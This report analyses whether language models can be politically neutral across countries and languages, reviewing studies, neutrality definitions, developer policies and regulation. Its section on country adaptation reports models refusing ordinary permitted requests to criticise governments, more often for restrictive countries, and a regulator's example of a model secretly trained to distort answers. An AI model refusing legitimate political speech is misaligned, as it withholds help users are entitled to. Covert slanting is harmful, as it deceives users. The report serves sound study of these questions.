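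In *Navigating the Political Compass*, Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025) gave the Political Compass Test to 15 models, first in English with an opening that stated one of 50 nationalities, such as "As a French citizen", and then in up to 33 languages with no nationality stated. The models' results were on average 1.24 points from their own mean when the nationality changed, 3.15 points when the language changed, and 3.0 points when both changed.

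Some of the movement between languages is probably error. The questions were machine translations, and even the best models could complete the test in only 28 of the languages. In Thai, every model answered "strongly disagree" to everything. The average position was closer to the middle across languages (−1.2 on economics and −1.9 on social issues) than across nationalities (−3.1 and −3.2), which could mean the models gave more random answers in languages they handled badly. Helwe and colleagues left the comparison with each country's real politics to future work, so their results do not give a slope.

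The smaller effect of nationality is also hard to interpret, because a prompt that begins "As a French citizen" makes the model play one French person, who could hold almost any view. Telling it that the user lives in France, or asking for an answer that the median French party would accept, might have a different effect.

### What the question's language changes

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, provide good evidence that movement between languages need not be adjustment. They gave five models the Political Compass Test in English, Spanish and French, four times in each language. Two of the models started from nearly the same economic position in English and moved in opposite directions:

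| Economic score | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.7 | −3.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.7 | −5.8 | −7.4 |

Even if the use of French always indicated France, these shifts could not both be towards the French political centre. Four or five of the ten pairs of models were in a different order in Spanish or French than in English, though some of those pairs were nearly tied.

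Translation does not explain most of these shifts. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues replaced the official Spanish and French questionnaires with new machine translations, 12 of the 13 clearest ones remained.

Amayuelas and colleagues studied texts that 11 models wrote in 16 languages, rather than questionnaire answers. They asked the models for texts supporting a policy, opposing it and discussing it neutrally. For each model, language and topic, they trained a simple classifier to tell the supporting and opposing texts apart. They then used the classifier to find where the neutral texts fell between the two sides, which they call the neutral point.

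Only 12% of the variation in the neutral point was systematic. The other 88% was between texts by the same model in the same language on the same topic, mostly because the prompts were worded differently. The question's language accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did. Language and its interactions accounted for about 7% of the total variation, but most of that depended on the topic, so a developer could not correct for Thai or Spanish by subtracting a fixed political lean.

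The models' neutral points moved in similar ways across languages, so each model's pattern was partly predictable from the other ten (average correlation 0.61). This may be because of the training texts in each language, or because all the models received the same translated phrases. Swapping one phrase for a synonym moved the neutral point by 0.16, compared with 0.28 for changing the language, so word choice could explain a good part of the effect. The pattern matched countries' cultural values no better than chance, which is evidence against adjustment, but the researchers did not compare it with party positions. The neutral point also moves if the model's supporting or opposing texts change, so it can't place a model among a country's parties.

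Some models barely change with language. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* tested 15 models on Ceron and colleagues' voting advice statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Only six answered consistently enough to compare across languages. Their overall political position did not differ significantly by language, though support for environmental protection was higher in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. Excluding inconsistent models and using five closely related languages probably explain part of the contrast with Helwe and colleagues' results.

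The researchers then trained two of the models on English party manifestos to make them more left-wing or right-wing. The models' answers shifted almost equally in all five languages. A developer who uses English text to train a model towards the British political centre may therefore also shift the answers it gives German and Spanish users.

### Why language is a poor stand-in for country

Even a model that adjusted perfectly to the language of a question could not fully adjust to the user's country, because a question in German may come from Germany, Austria or Switzerland. Swiss cantons tax people's wealth every year, while Germany and Austria stopped doing so in the 1990s. If a user asks in German whether there should be a wealth tax, answering "yes" supports existing policy in Zurich but a major reform in Berlin or Vienna. Suppose the median parties of three countries that share a language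 are at 3, 5 and 7. A model that can use only the language does best by answering at 5, which is two points off in two of the countries.

Political words can also mean different things in countries that share a language. Levy Yeyati and colleagues asked models to answer as supporters of five Argentine political camps, including *libertario*. In Argentina the word now suggests the free-market politics of Javier Milei, but in Spain it has long been a name for anarchists. Assigning these identities also changed how the question's language affected the answers. Without an assigned identity, Qwen-2.5's answers hardly differed between languages, but they differed clearly under four of the five identities.

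*Bias Beyond Borders* (Nadeem, Seth and colleagues, 2026) describes its evaluation as covering 50 countries but reports its main results by language. Spain, Mexico, Colombia, Argentina, Peru and Venezuela share one Spanish score, which cannot show whether the model treats politics in Spain and Peru differently.

Nadeem and colleagues also propose a correction, which treats differences between languages as a fault. It first aligns the model's internal numbers for each language with those for English. Then, as the model generates an answer, it subtracts a direction associated with political bias, subtracting more when the model is more certain of its next token. This brought the answers in most languages close to the test's neutral point. But if a model ought to answer Danes and Americans differently, the correction would also remove some of that difference. They acknowledge that using English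 as the reference may carry over an English-centred bias.

The reverse problem arises where one country has several languages. Swiss voters decide on the same proposals in four languages, yet some models in the referendum study changed many of their votes when the language changed. A model that reliably adjusted to the user's country would give the same answers in all four languages.

### The developer's country

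A model may also reflect the politics of the country where its developer works. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) asked models to describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The moral judgements in the descriptions differed between models from different regions, and the same model's judgements differed between languages. American models also differed from one another on progressive values, so the developer's country does not fully explain the differences.

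*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* found no detectable effect of the developer's country on models' Smartvote answers about Swiss domestic policy (p = 0.872). The two results are compatible because governments have strong interests in how people describe their leaders and rivals, and developers may train their models to suit those interests, but few governments have a reason to care about a model's position on the Swiss minimum wage.

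*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared models from different countries, varying the language of the questions and the nationality assigned to the model. It measured how closely the models' answers matched those of people from each country on two questionnaires about values and morality. Chinese models' answers still leaned towards those of Americans. On the moral questionnaire, using a country's language or assigning its nationality moved a model towards that country's people more readily when its developer was also from there. The same instruction may work better for some countries than for others, depending on the model. But these questionnaires cover general values, and people with the same values can support different parties.

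### A test with vignettes

Anchoring vignettes could show whether a model's use of a political scale changes with the country or the language. Levy Yeyati and colleagues discuss differential item functioning as a possible reason why scores in different languages are not comparable, but their experiment compares questionnaires instead of using vignettes. A vignette test could work as follows:

1. Write new descriptions of a left, a centre and a right party, with concrete policies such as tax rates. The published Chapel Hill vignettes may be in the training data, along with experts' ratings of them.
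2. Have the model rate each description from 0 to 10 in a separate conversation, so that one rating cannot influence the next. Repeat this with several wordings.
3. Vary the stated country while keeping the language fixed, for example Spain, Mexico and Argentina in Spanish. Then vary the language while keeping the country fixed, for example German, French and Italian for Switzerland.
4. Estimate the model's shift and stretch under each condition, and use them to correct its ratings of real parties' texts.

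The judge that halved distances would rate vignettes with true positions of 2 and 8 as 3.5 and 6.5. Its stretch is (6.5 − 3.5) / (8 − 2) = 0.5, and its shift is 3.5 − 0.5 × 2 = 2.5. It rated the chatbot's text 3, so the corrected position is (3 − 2.5) / 0.5 = 1, the same as party A's. The correction works only if the judge compresses its ratings of real texts and vignettes equally. The researcher should check this with party texts that experts in several countries have placed using the same vignettes.

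Vignettes can correct the ratings a model gives as a judge, but they don't show whether its own answers suit a country. For that, the researcher could give the model the same policy questions for several countries, code the answers on the common scale and calculate the slope. Running the test with and without each country's current laws and party positions in the prompt would help separate missing knowledge from a failure to adjust:

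| Model | Slope without the facts | Slope with the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks the knowledge but can adjust | Near 0 | Near 1 |
| Has the knowledge but does not adjust | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Has the knowledge and adjusts | Near 1 | Near 1 |

The prompt should ask for an answer suited to the country's political centre, since a model given only the facts might have no reason to change its position. The researcher should also include a condition with invented party positions. If the model follows those as closely as the real ones, it can adjust to any country it is given accurate information about. If it follows only the real positions, it is probably relying on what it learned in training, and would be slow to adjust when a party changes its positions.

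## Whether one model can be neutral everywhere

Whether a model's answers ought to follow each country's political centre depends on what "neutral" means.

### Four meanings of neutrality

People use the word for at least four things:

- Equal distance: the model's position is equally far from every party.
- Closeness to the centre: the model's position matches that of the median legislator or the median voter.
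- Equal treatment: the model gives people with opposing requests the same quality of help.
- Declining: the model takes no position.

A model can rarely be equally distant from more than two parties. If three parties are at 2, 5 and 8 on a single scale, no point is equally far from all of them. Adding a second scale can create such a point but put it off the scale. If the same parties are at 5, 5.5 and 5 on GAL-TAN, the only point equally far from all three has a GAL-TAN score of −3.75. A more practical definition of neutrality uses the average of the parties' positions, where the total distance to parties on the left equals the total distance to parties on the right.

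A model in the exact middle of a three-party system also favours one party, because it is closer to the centre party than to the other two.

Equal treatment doesn't require the model to hold any particular position. A model that wrote equally good speeches for every party could pass Anthropic's paired-prompt test while answering all policy questions as the most left-wing party would. It would also not be declining to take sides, since each speech takes one. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and that other measures might give quite different results from its own.

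### When a party splits

Even the definitions of neutrality that use a position can move in opposite directions. In an invented country, the Left party is at 2 and wins 41% of the vote, the Centre is at 5 with 10%, and the Right is at 8 with 49%. Each voter shares her party's position, and parties with at least 5% of the vote receive seats in proportion to their votes.

The Left then splits over a quarrel between its leaders. The two new parties have identical programmes, and one wins 37% of the vote and the other 4%. The smaller one misses the threshold, so the Right now has 49 of every 96 seats, a majority.

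| Definition of the centre | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the parties that stood | 5 | 4.25 |
| Median party | 5 | Anywhere from 2 to 5 |
| Median voter | 5 | 5 |
| Median legislator | 5 | 8 |

A model at 5 was neutral by all of these definitions before the split. Afterwards it is right of the average party and three points left of the median legislator, although neither the model nor any voter has changed position. The split wouldn't affect a model that declined to take positions. A test of equal treatment would need new pairs of requests, and the researcher would have to decide whether a party with 4% of the vote deserves as much help as one with 49%.

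### Why a fixed position fails somewhere

Even if everyone agreed to define neutrality as matching the position of a country's median voter, a model with one fixed position could not be neutral in two countries whose median voters hold different positions.

Let m be the model's position, and let L and H be the lowest and highest national centres. If m is between them, its distances from the two add up to the range:

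(m − L) + (H − m) = H − L

At least one distance must therefore be half the range or more. Moving m outside the range makes the larger distance even greater. The smallest possible worst-case error is (H − L) / 2, which occurs only when m is at the midpoint.

For countries with centres at 4.0, 5.0 and 6.5, the range is 2.5, so the midpoint, 5.25, has the smallest worst-case error, 1.25. Other positions are also reasonable. The last row of the table assumes that 60% of users live in country A and 20% in each of the others.

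| Aim | Model's position | Error in A (4.0) | Error in B (5.0) | Error in C (6.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst-case error | 5.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Smallest average error per country | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Smallest average error per user | 4.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

A developer that minimises the average error per user will match country A exactly, because most of its users are there. People in country C would then get a model 2.5 points to the left of their centre, even if the developer had no political motive.

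Whether a model can be neutral in all three countries depends on how much error people will accept. No fixed position is within 1 point of every country's centre, but 5.25 is within 1.25 points of each. Adding a country changes the smallest worst-case error only if its centre is outside the existing range. A fourth country at 8.0 would raise that error to 2.0. With several scales, the result applies to each one separately, so a model might be close enough to every centre on economics but not on GAL-TAN.

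The first of the argument's two assumptions is that a common scale exists. If experts in country C use higher numbers than experts in country A, the two centres could be the same position. A researcher can partly avoid this problem by using shared statements like those of EU&I. Provided the statements mean the same thing in both countries, a model whose answers are left of the median party in one and right of it in the other cannot match both.

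The second assumption is that the model takes the same position everywhere. Some models' answers change with the language of the question, so the formula does not describe them exactly. This variation makes a model more neutral only if its answers move towards the national centres.

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no point on the political spectrum is neutral, even within one country, because moderate views are a political position too. They add that taking no position favours whichever side is stronger. They also point to technical obstacles, such as biased training data and the randomness of models' outputs. Because of this randomness, a particular answer can be biased even if the average is not.

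Their first argument depends partly on how neutrality is defined. Someone who defines it as matching the median voter can accept that the median is a position and still want models to hold it. The fixed-position argument applies even under that definition. Fisher and colleagues do not give up on neutrality, however. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat it as a matter of degree and propose eight ways to approximate it, each with its own drawbacks. Several of these might avoid the fixed-position problem.

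### Adapting to the country

The most direct solution is to let the model's position vary by country, so that it answers at 4.0 in country A and 6.5 in country C. The best argument for this is that it matches what users usually mean, since a Dane who asks for a moderate policy wants one that counts as moderate in Denmark. If the model knows the country and its parties, the error can fall to zero in every country.

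The objection is that the model would follow the local centre even where a government had moved it by force. Suppose parties at 2, 5 and 8 hold 30%, 25% and 45% of the seats, so the median legislator is at 5. The government, led by the party at 8, bans the party at 2, whose voters stay at home. The party at 8 now has 64% of the seats, and the median legislator is at 8. The ban would move a model that followed the median legislator three points towards the government. Following the median voter in opinion surveys would be safer, but people who fear punishment may not tell an interviewer what they think.

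The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) provides some evidence that models' outputs already vary with countries' restrictions on speech. The board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it. The Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles III but declined to write them against the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader.

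The board sent its requests from an Australian internet address, mainly to computers in the United States. Yet when Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a protest flyer, it cited Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which forbid insulting the monarch. The models weren't following the law where the user was, so a campaigner in Australia could be refused help because of a Thai law.

The board emphasises that the cause is uncertain, and it used only a small number of prompts. Countries that restrict speech also tend to punish protesters, so a model trained to avoid endangering people might refuse more often for that reason. The models' opinions fit this explanation fairly well. The models were more likely to support permissive governments than restrictive ones, but also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, usually because of the danger. Whatever the cause, a model that adapts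 to what is normal in each country may also learn that country's censorship.

A developer could respond by fixing the model's position on human rights and letting it adapt on everything else. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, has a similar rule. Under it, models should normally discuss moral questions such as euthanasia without taking a stance, but clearly state that fundamental violations of human rights, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong.

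The rule is easy to apply to slavery, which no serious party defends, but much harder to apply to abortion or same-sex marriage, where the two sides disagree about whether a fundamental right is at stake. These issues are part of the GAL-TAN scale, so deciding which of them count as rights partly determines the model's position on it. Economic policy raises the same difficulty. The United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes medical care in the right to an adequate standard of living, which some people would read as support for a larger state.

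Models have also differed in which questions they answer directly. Fisher and colleagues turned articles of the Declaration into 48 questions that they thought a model should answer directly. GPT-4o did so 64.6% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time. Both models are old, but every developer still has to choose between a direct answer and a survey of opinion.

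### Describing all sides

A model could avoid taking a position by describing the positions other people hold. Fisher and colleagues call this reasonable pluralism, after the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that people in a free society will always have conflicting but reasonable views. The best argument for it is that users get more information and make up their own minds. It is also practical, since GPT-4o presented several viewpoints on American political questions 99.3% of the time, although DeepSeek's R1 took a side on about a fifth of them.

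The model must still choose which views to include. Rawls deliberately left "reasonable" vague, as Fisher and colleagues point out, and including every view would make answers long and confusing. Differences between national debates make the choice harder. An answer for Americans about who should pay for health care would include the case against a government programme. In Denmark, where the parties agree on tax funding, giving that case half the answer would misrepresent the debate. Leaving it out would treat the Danish consensus as the limit of reasonable opinion, which is unfair to the few Danes who reject it.

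OpenAI's rule is to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". The rule doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 10% in another favour private health insurance, and the evidence is equally good for both sides. The case for insurance should then fill 60% of the answer in the first country and 10% in the second. The best compromise for a single answer in both countries is 35%, which is 25 percentage points off in each. The fixed-position problem therefore applies to the balance of an answer as well as to the position it takes.

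Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support, a standard known as the Ideological Turing Test. Only a party's supporters can judge this, so a test with American readers would not show whether Claude describes Danish or Japanese parties well.

Some political positions may be harder for models to argue for than others. When Azzopardi and Moshfeghi told 27 models to adopt extreme roles on the Political Compass, only seven covered more than half of the possible positions. Most could not or would not argue for authoritarian views, or for views that were economically right-wing and socially liberal. A model with these gaps might struggle to argue for either side of the main divide in a country with the eastern European pairing of positions. This needs checking against real parties' programmes, because the test used extreme positions and models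 that are now old, and "authoritarian" isn't the same as "traditional".

### Refusing

A model that refuses every political question has no position, so it cannot be too far from any country's centre. Fisher and colleagues rate refusal highly for safety, fairness and clarity, since users can easily tell that the model has declined. But users learn nothing from a refusal, which could harm them in some cases, such as when members of a minority ask what their legal rights are.

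OpenAI opposes refusing to discuss divisive topics. It says refusal is itself a form of agenda, because silence implicitly endorses the status quo. Fisher and colleagues similarly argue that inaction favours the stronger side. This argument is strongest where the government controls other sources of information. The *Model Spec* includes an example question about Tiananmen Square. OpenAI wants a direct account of the 1989 massacre, and counts both a refusal and an answer about the square's architecture and history as violations.

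For a refusal policy to be neutral across countries, the model would also have to refuse equally everywhere. The Oversight Board found that refusals were unequal. A developer could try to enforce a list of banned topics, but it would have to differ by country. A list based on American politics would include abortion and gun control but might leave out Article 9 of the Japanese constitution. The model would then answer a question about amending Article 9 as if it were an ordinary legal matter.

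Models sometimes give advice even after formally refusing to, as happened in the Hungarian election test. Simon argues that the careful opening may have made the later advice seem more trustworthy.

### Letting users choose

A developer could let users choose the assistant's politics. They might ask for a conservative assistant, a socialist one, or one near the centre of their country's politics. Fisher and colleagues use the term "reflective neutrality" for a system that reflects each user's own views. This approach respects people's choices, and the developer doesn't have to pick one position for the whole world.

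OpenAI makes its models objective by default but lets users override this. Its election policy describes the aim as "objective by default, with the user in control". Anthropic lets companies that build products on Claude configure it to reflect their own values, rather than requiring them to follow its standards of even-handedness.

The developer must still choose a default position or method for people who change nothing. If someone selects "centrist", the developer must also decide which country's centre to use. A company may also make the choice instead of the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business tells the model to oppose affirmative action, and a customer who asks the model for its view gets an argument against the policy. OpenAI notes that the customer may not know about the instruction.

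Reflective neutrality also conflicts with one kind of equal treatment. Fisher and colleagues define uniform neutrality as giving users the same answer regardless of their identity or location, which a model can't do if it mirrors each user's politics. They add that people tend to prefer models that reinforce their existing views, and that a biased model can influence even people who know about its bias.

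### Offering several national models

If one model cannot match the political centre of every country, each country could have its own, with local institutions deciding how it handles local politics. A Danish public body knows more about Danish parties than an American company does, and it is more accountable to Danish voters, who can remove the politicians who oversee it.

A government that controls the national model would have the same opportunity as one that bans its opponents. National models could also reduce the choice available to each user. Fisher and colleagues' last approximation, neutrality through diversity, requires enough variation among the models in use. They express it as a minimum variance:

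Var(M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)) > k

Here M₁(x) to Mₙ(x) are the answers of n models to the question x, and k is the required amount of variation. Twenty national models with different politics would easily pass this test worldwide, even if each citizen could use only one of them. To be useful to voters, the models would have to vary within each country. Even within a country, variance alone is not enough, since models at 0 and 10 would pass without offering anything to a voter at 5. Users would also need to know each model's politics, and Fisher and colleagues note that developers seldom publish this.

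OpenAI plans ten projects with individual countries or regions as the first phase of its OpenAI for Countries programme. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) explains that the programme adapts a global model because few countries can develop the most advanced models themselves. A pilot in Estonia gives students a version of ChatGPT that uses the local curriculum. In OpenAI's own consumer products, such adaptation is allowed to change the language or tone of an answer but not its substance or the balance of facts, so the Estonian version is not supposed to adopt Estonian political views.

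### Questions of fact

Factual questions need a different standard, because the correct answer does not depend on where a country's parties stand. Suppose the governing party says unemployment is 4%, the opposition says 8%, and reliable statistics show 4%. A model that answers 6% is midway between the parties but wrong. For questions like this, the slope of a model's answers on the national centre should be zero.

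The correct answer to a question can vary between countries if the facts do. "Is there a wealth tax?" has different answers in Zurich and Berlin, so a model is accurate when it answers Swiss and German users differently. But it is inaccurate if it changes the death toll of the same massacre depending on the user's country.

OpenAI explicitly separates factual questions from moral ones. On factual questions, its models should rely on evidence and emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, they should present the context, including laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, without taking a stance. Anthropic's guidance groups them differently. It wants Claude to be factually accurate on every topic and to represent several perspectives wherever people lack an "empirical or moral consensus".

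Many political questions involve both facts and values. Whether a country should raise taxes on the wealthy depends partly on how much money the tax would bring in and how many people would leave to avoid it, and partly on how much inequality is acceptable. Evidence can narrow the range of answers to the factual part, and the likely effects may differ between a country with open borders and one without. It makes sense to ask how close a model is to the parties only on the question of value.

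A model can also favour a side using only true statements. An answer that gives three accurate facts about the revenue from a wealth tax and none about its costs is one-sided. OpenAI counts selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as steering. Fisher and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which a model is asked how much to spend on schools and avoids the question by giving their current share of the budget. Some readers may take that figure as a recommendation.

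### Developers' rules outside the United States

OpenAI and Anthropic both apply one set of principles everywhere instead of following each country's centre. Anthropic extends its aim of equal treatment to elections around the world, but some of the categories it uses in training come from American politics. For example, it has trained Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Those labels work less well in countries where "liberal" means support for free markets, or where the main dispute is over regional independence.

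Developers also face political pressure in the United States to show that their models are neutral there. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its test as the Trump administration intensified a campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by how much they matter in current public debate. This would be useful in other countries too, since the same topic could have different weights in Spain and Japan.

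A company with a uniform policy still has to deal with national laws. OpenAI promises that if a law forces it to omit something from ChatGPT, it will tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why. The Oversight Board wants companies to go further by disclosing government requests that affect their models, including during training, and telling users when informal pressure has influenced an answer. It also wants them to look for restrictions that a model has picked up unintentionally. A notice about legal omissions would not cover these restrictions, because the developer may not know they exist.

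### Regulators and their critics

In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement on AI companies with undisclosed ideological aims. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) quotes the statement's example of a company that secretly trains a model to give ideologically distorted answers to "a factual question". A company may avoid liability by truthfully disclosing its model's aims, if the disclosure is prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect.

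The proposal therefore requires honesty more than neutrality. It would seem to permit an openly socialist or conservative model, and it partly resembles Fisher and colleagues' "political nutrition label", which would list a model's biases by type. They recommend separate labels for different countries and languages. A label based only on American politics could mislead Danish users.

Critics object to the government deciding which answers count as distorted. The Washington Legal Foundation warns against a "Federal Truth Commission" in *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026). In *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort* (2026), the media advocacy group Free Press similarly calls the proposal an unconstitutional attempt to police speech. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, considers the FTC's concern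 speculative and contrasts it with the Oversight Board's evidence of actual refusals.

The dispute also shows that governments within one country can disagree about what neutrality requires. The FTC (2026) argues that Colorado's AI law appears to make companies change their models' outputs to suit the state's ideological objectives, and that federal law overrides such a law where the two conflict.

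The European Union's rules focus on risk. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess foreseeable harm to democratic processes, as Simon explains. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess risks to public debate and elections. The European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, giving OpenAI four months to comply, according to *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (Mast, 2026).

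Stan (2026) reports in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the EU's decision covers ChatGPT's retrieval of information but not its conversational function. If so, a slanted description of a party might fall under the Digital Services Act when ChatGPT finds it on a website, but not when the model generates it from its training. Simon sees a similar gap between the two laws, because chatbots combine search with personalised answers.

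Neither set of duties, as she describes them, specifies where the political centre is in any of the 27 member states. Liberties wants chatbots to stop giving personalised voting advice unless they meet high standards of accuracy and consistency, and to send voters to official election sites and established voting advice applications. The organisations that run those applications would then choose the statements and parties for their own country, and the chatbot would not need a position of its own.
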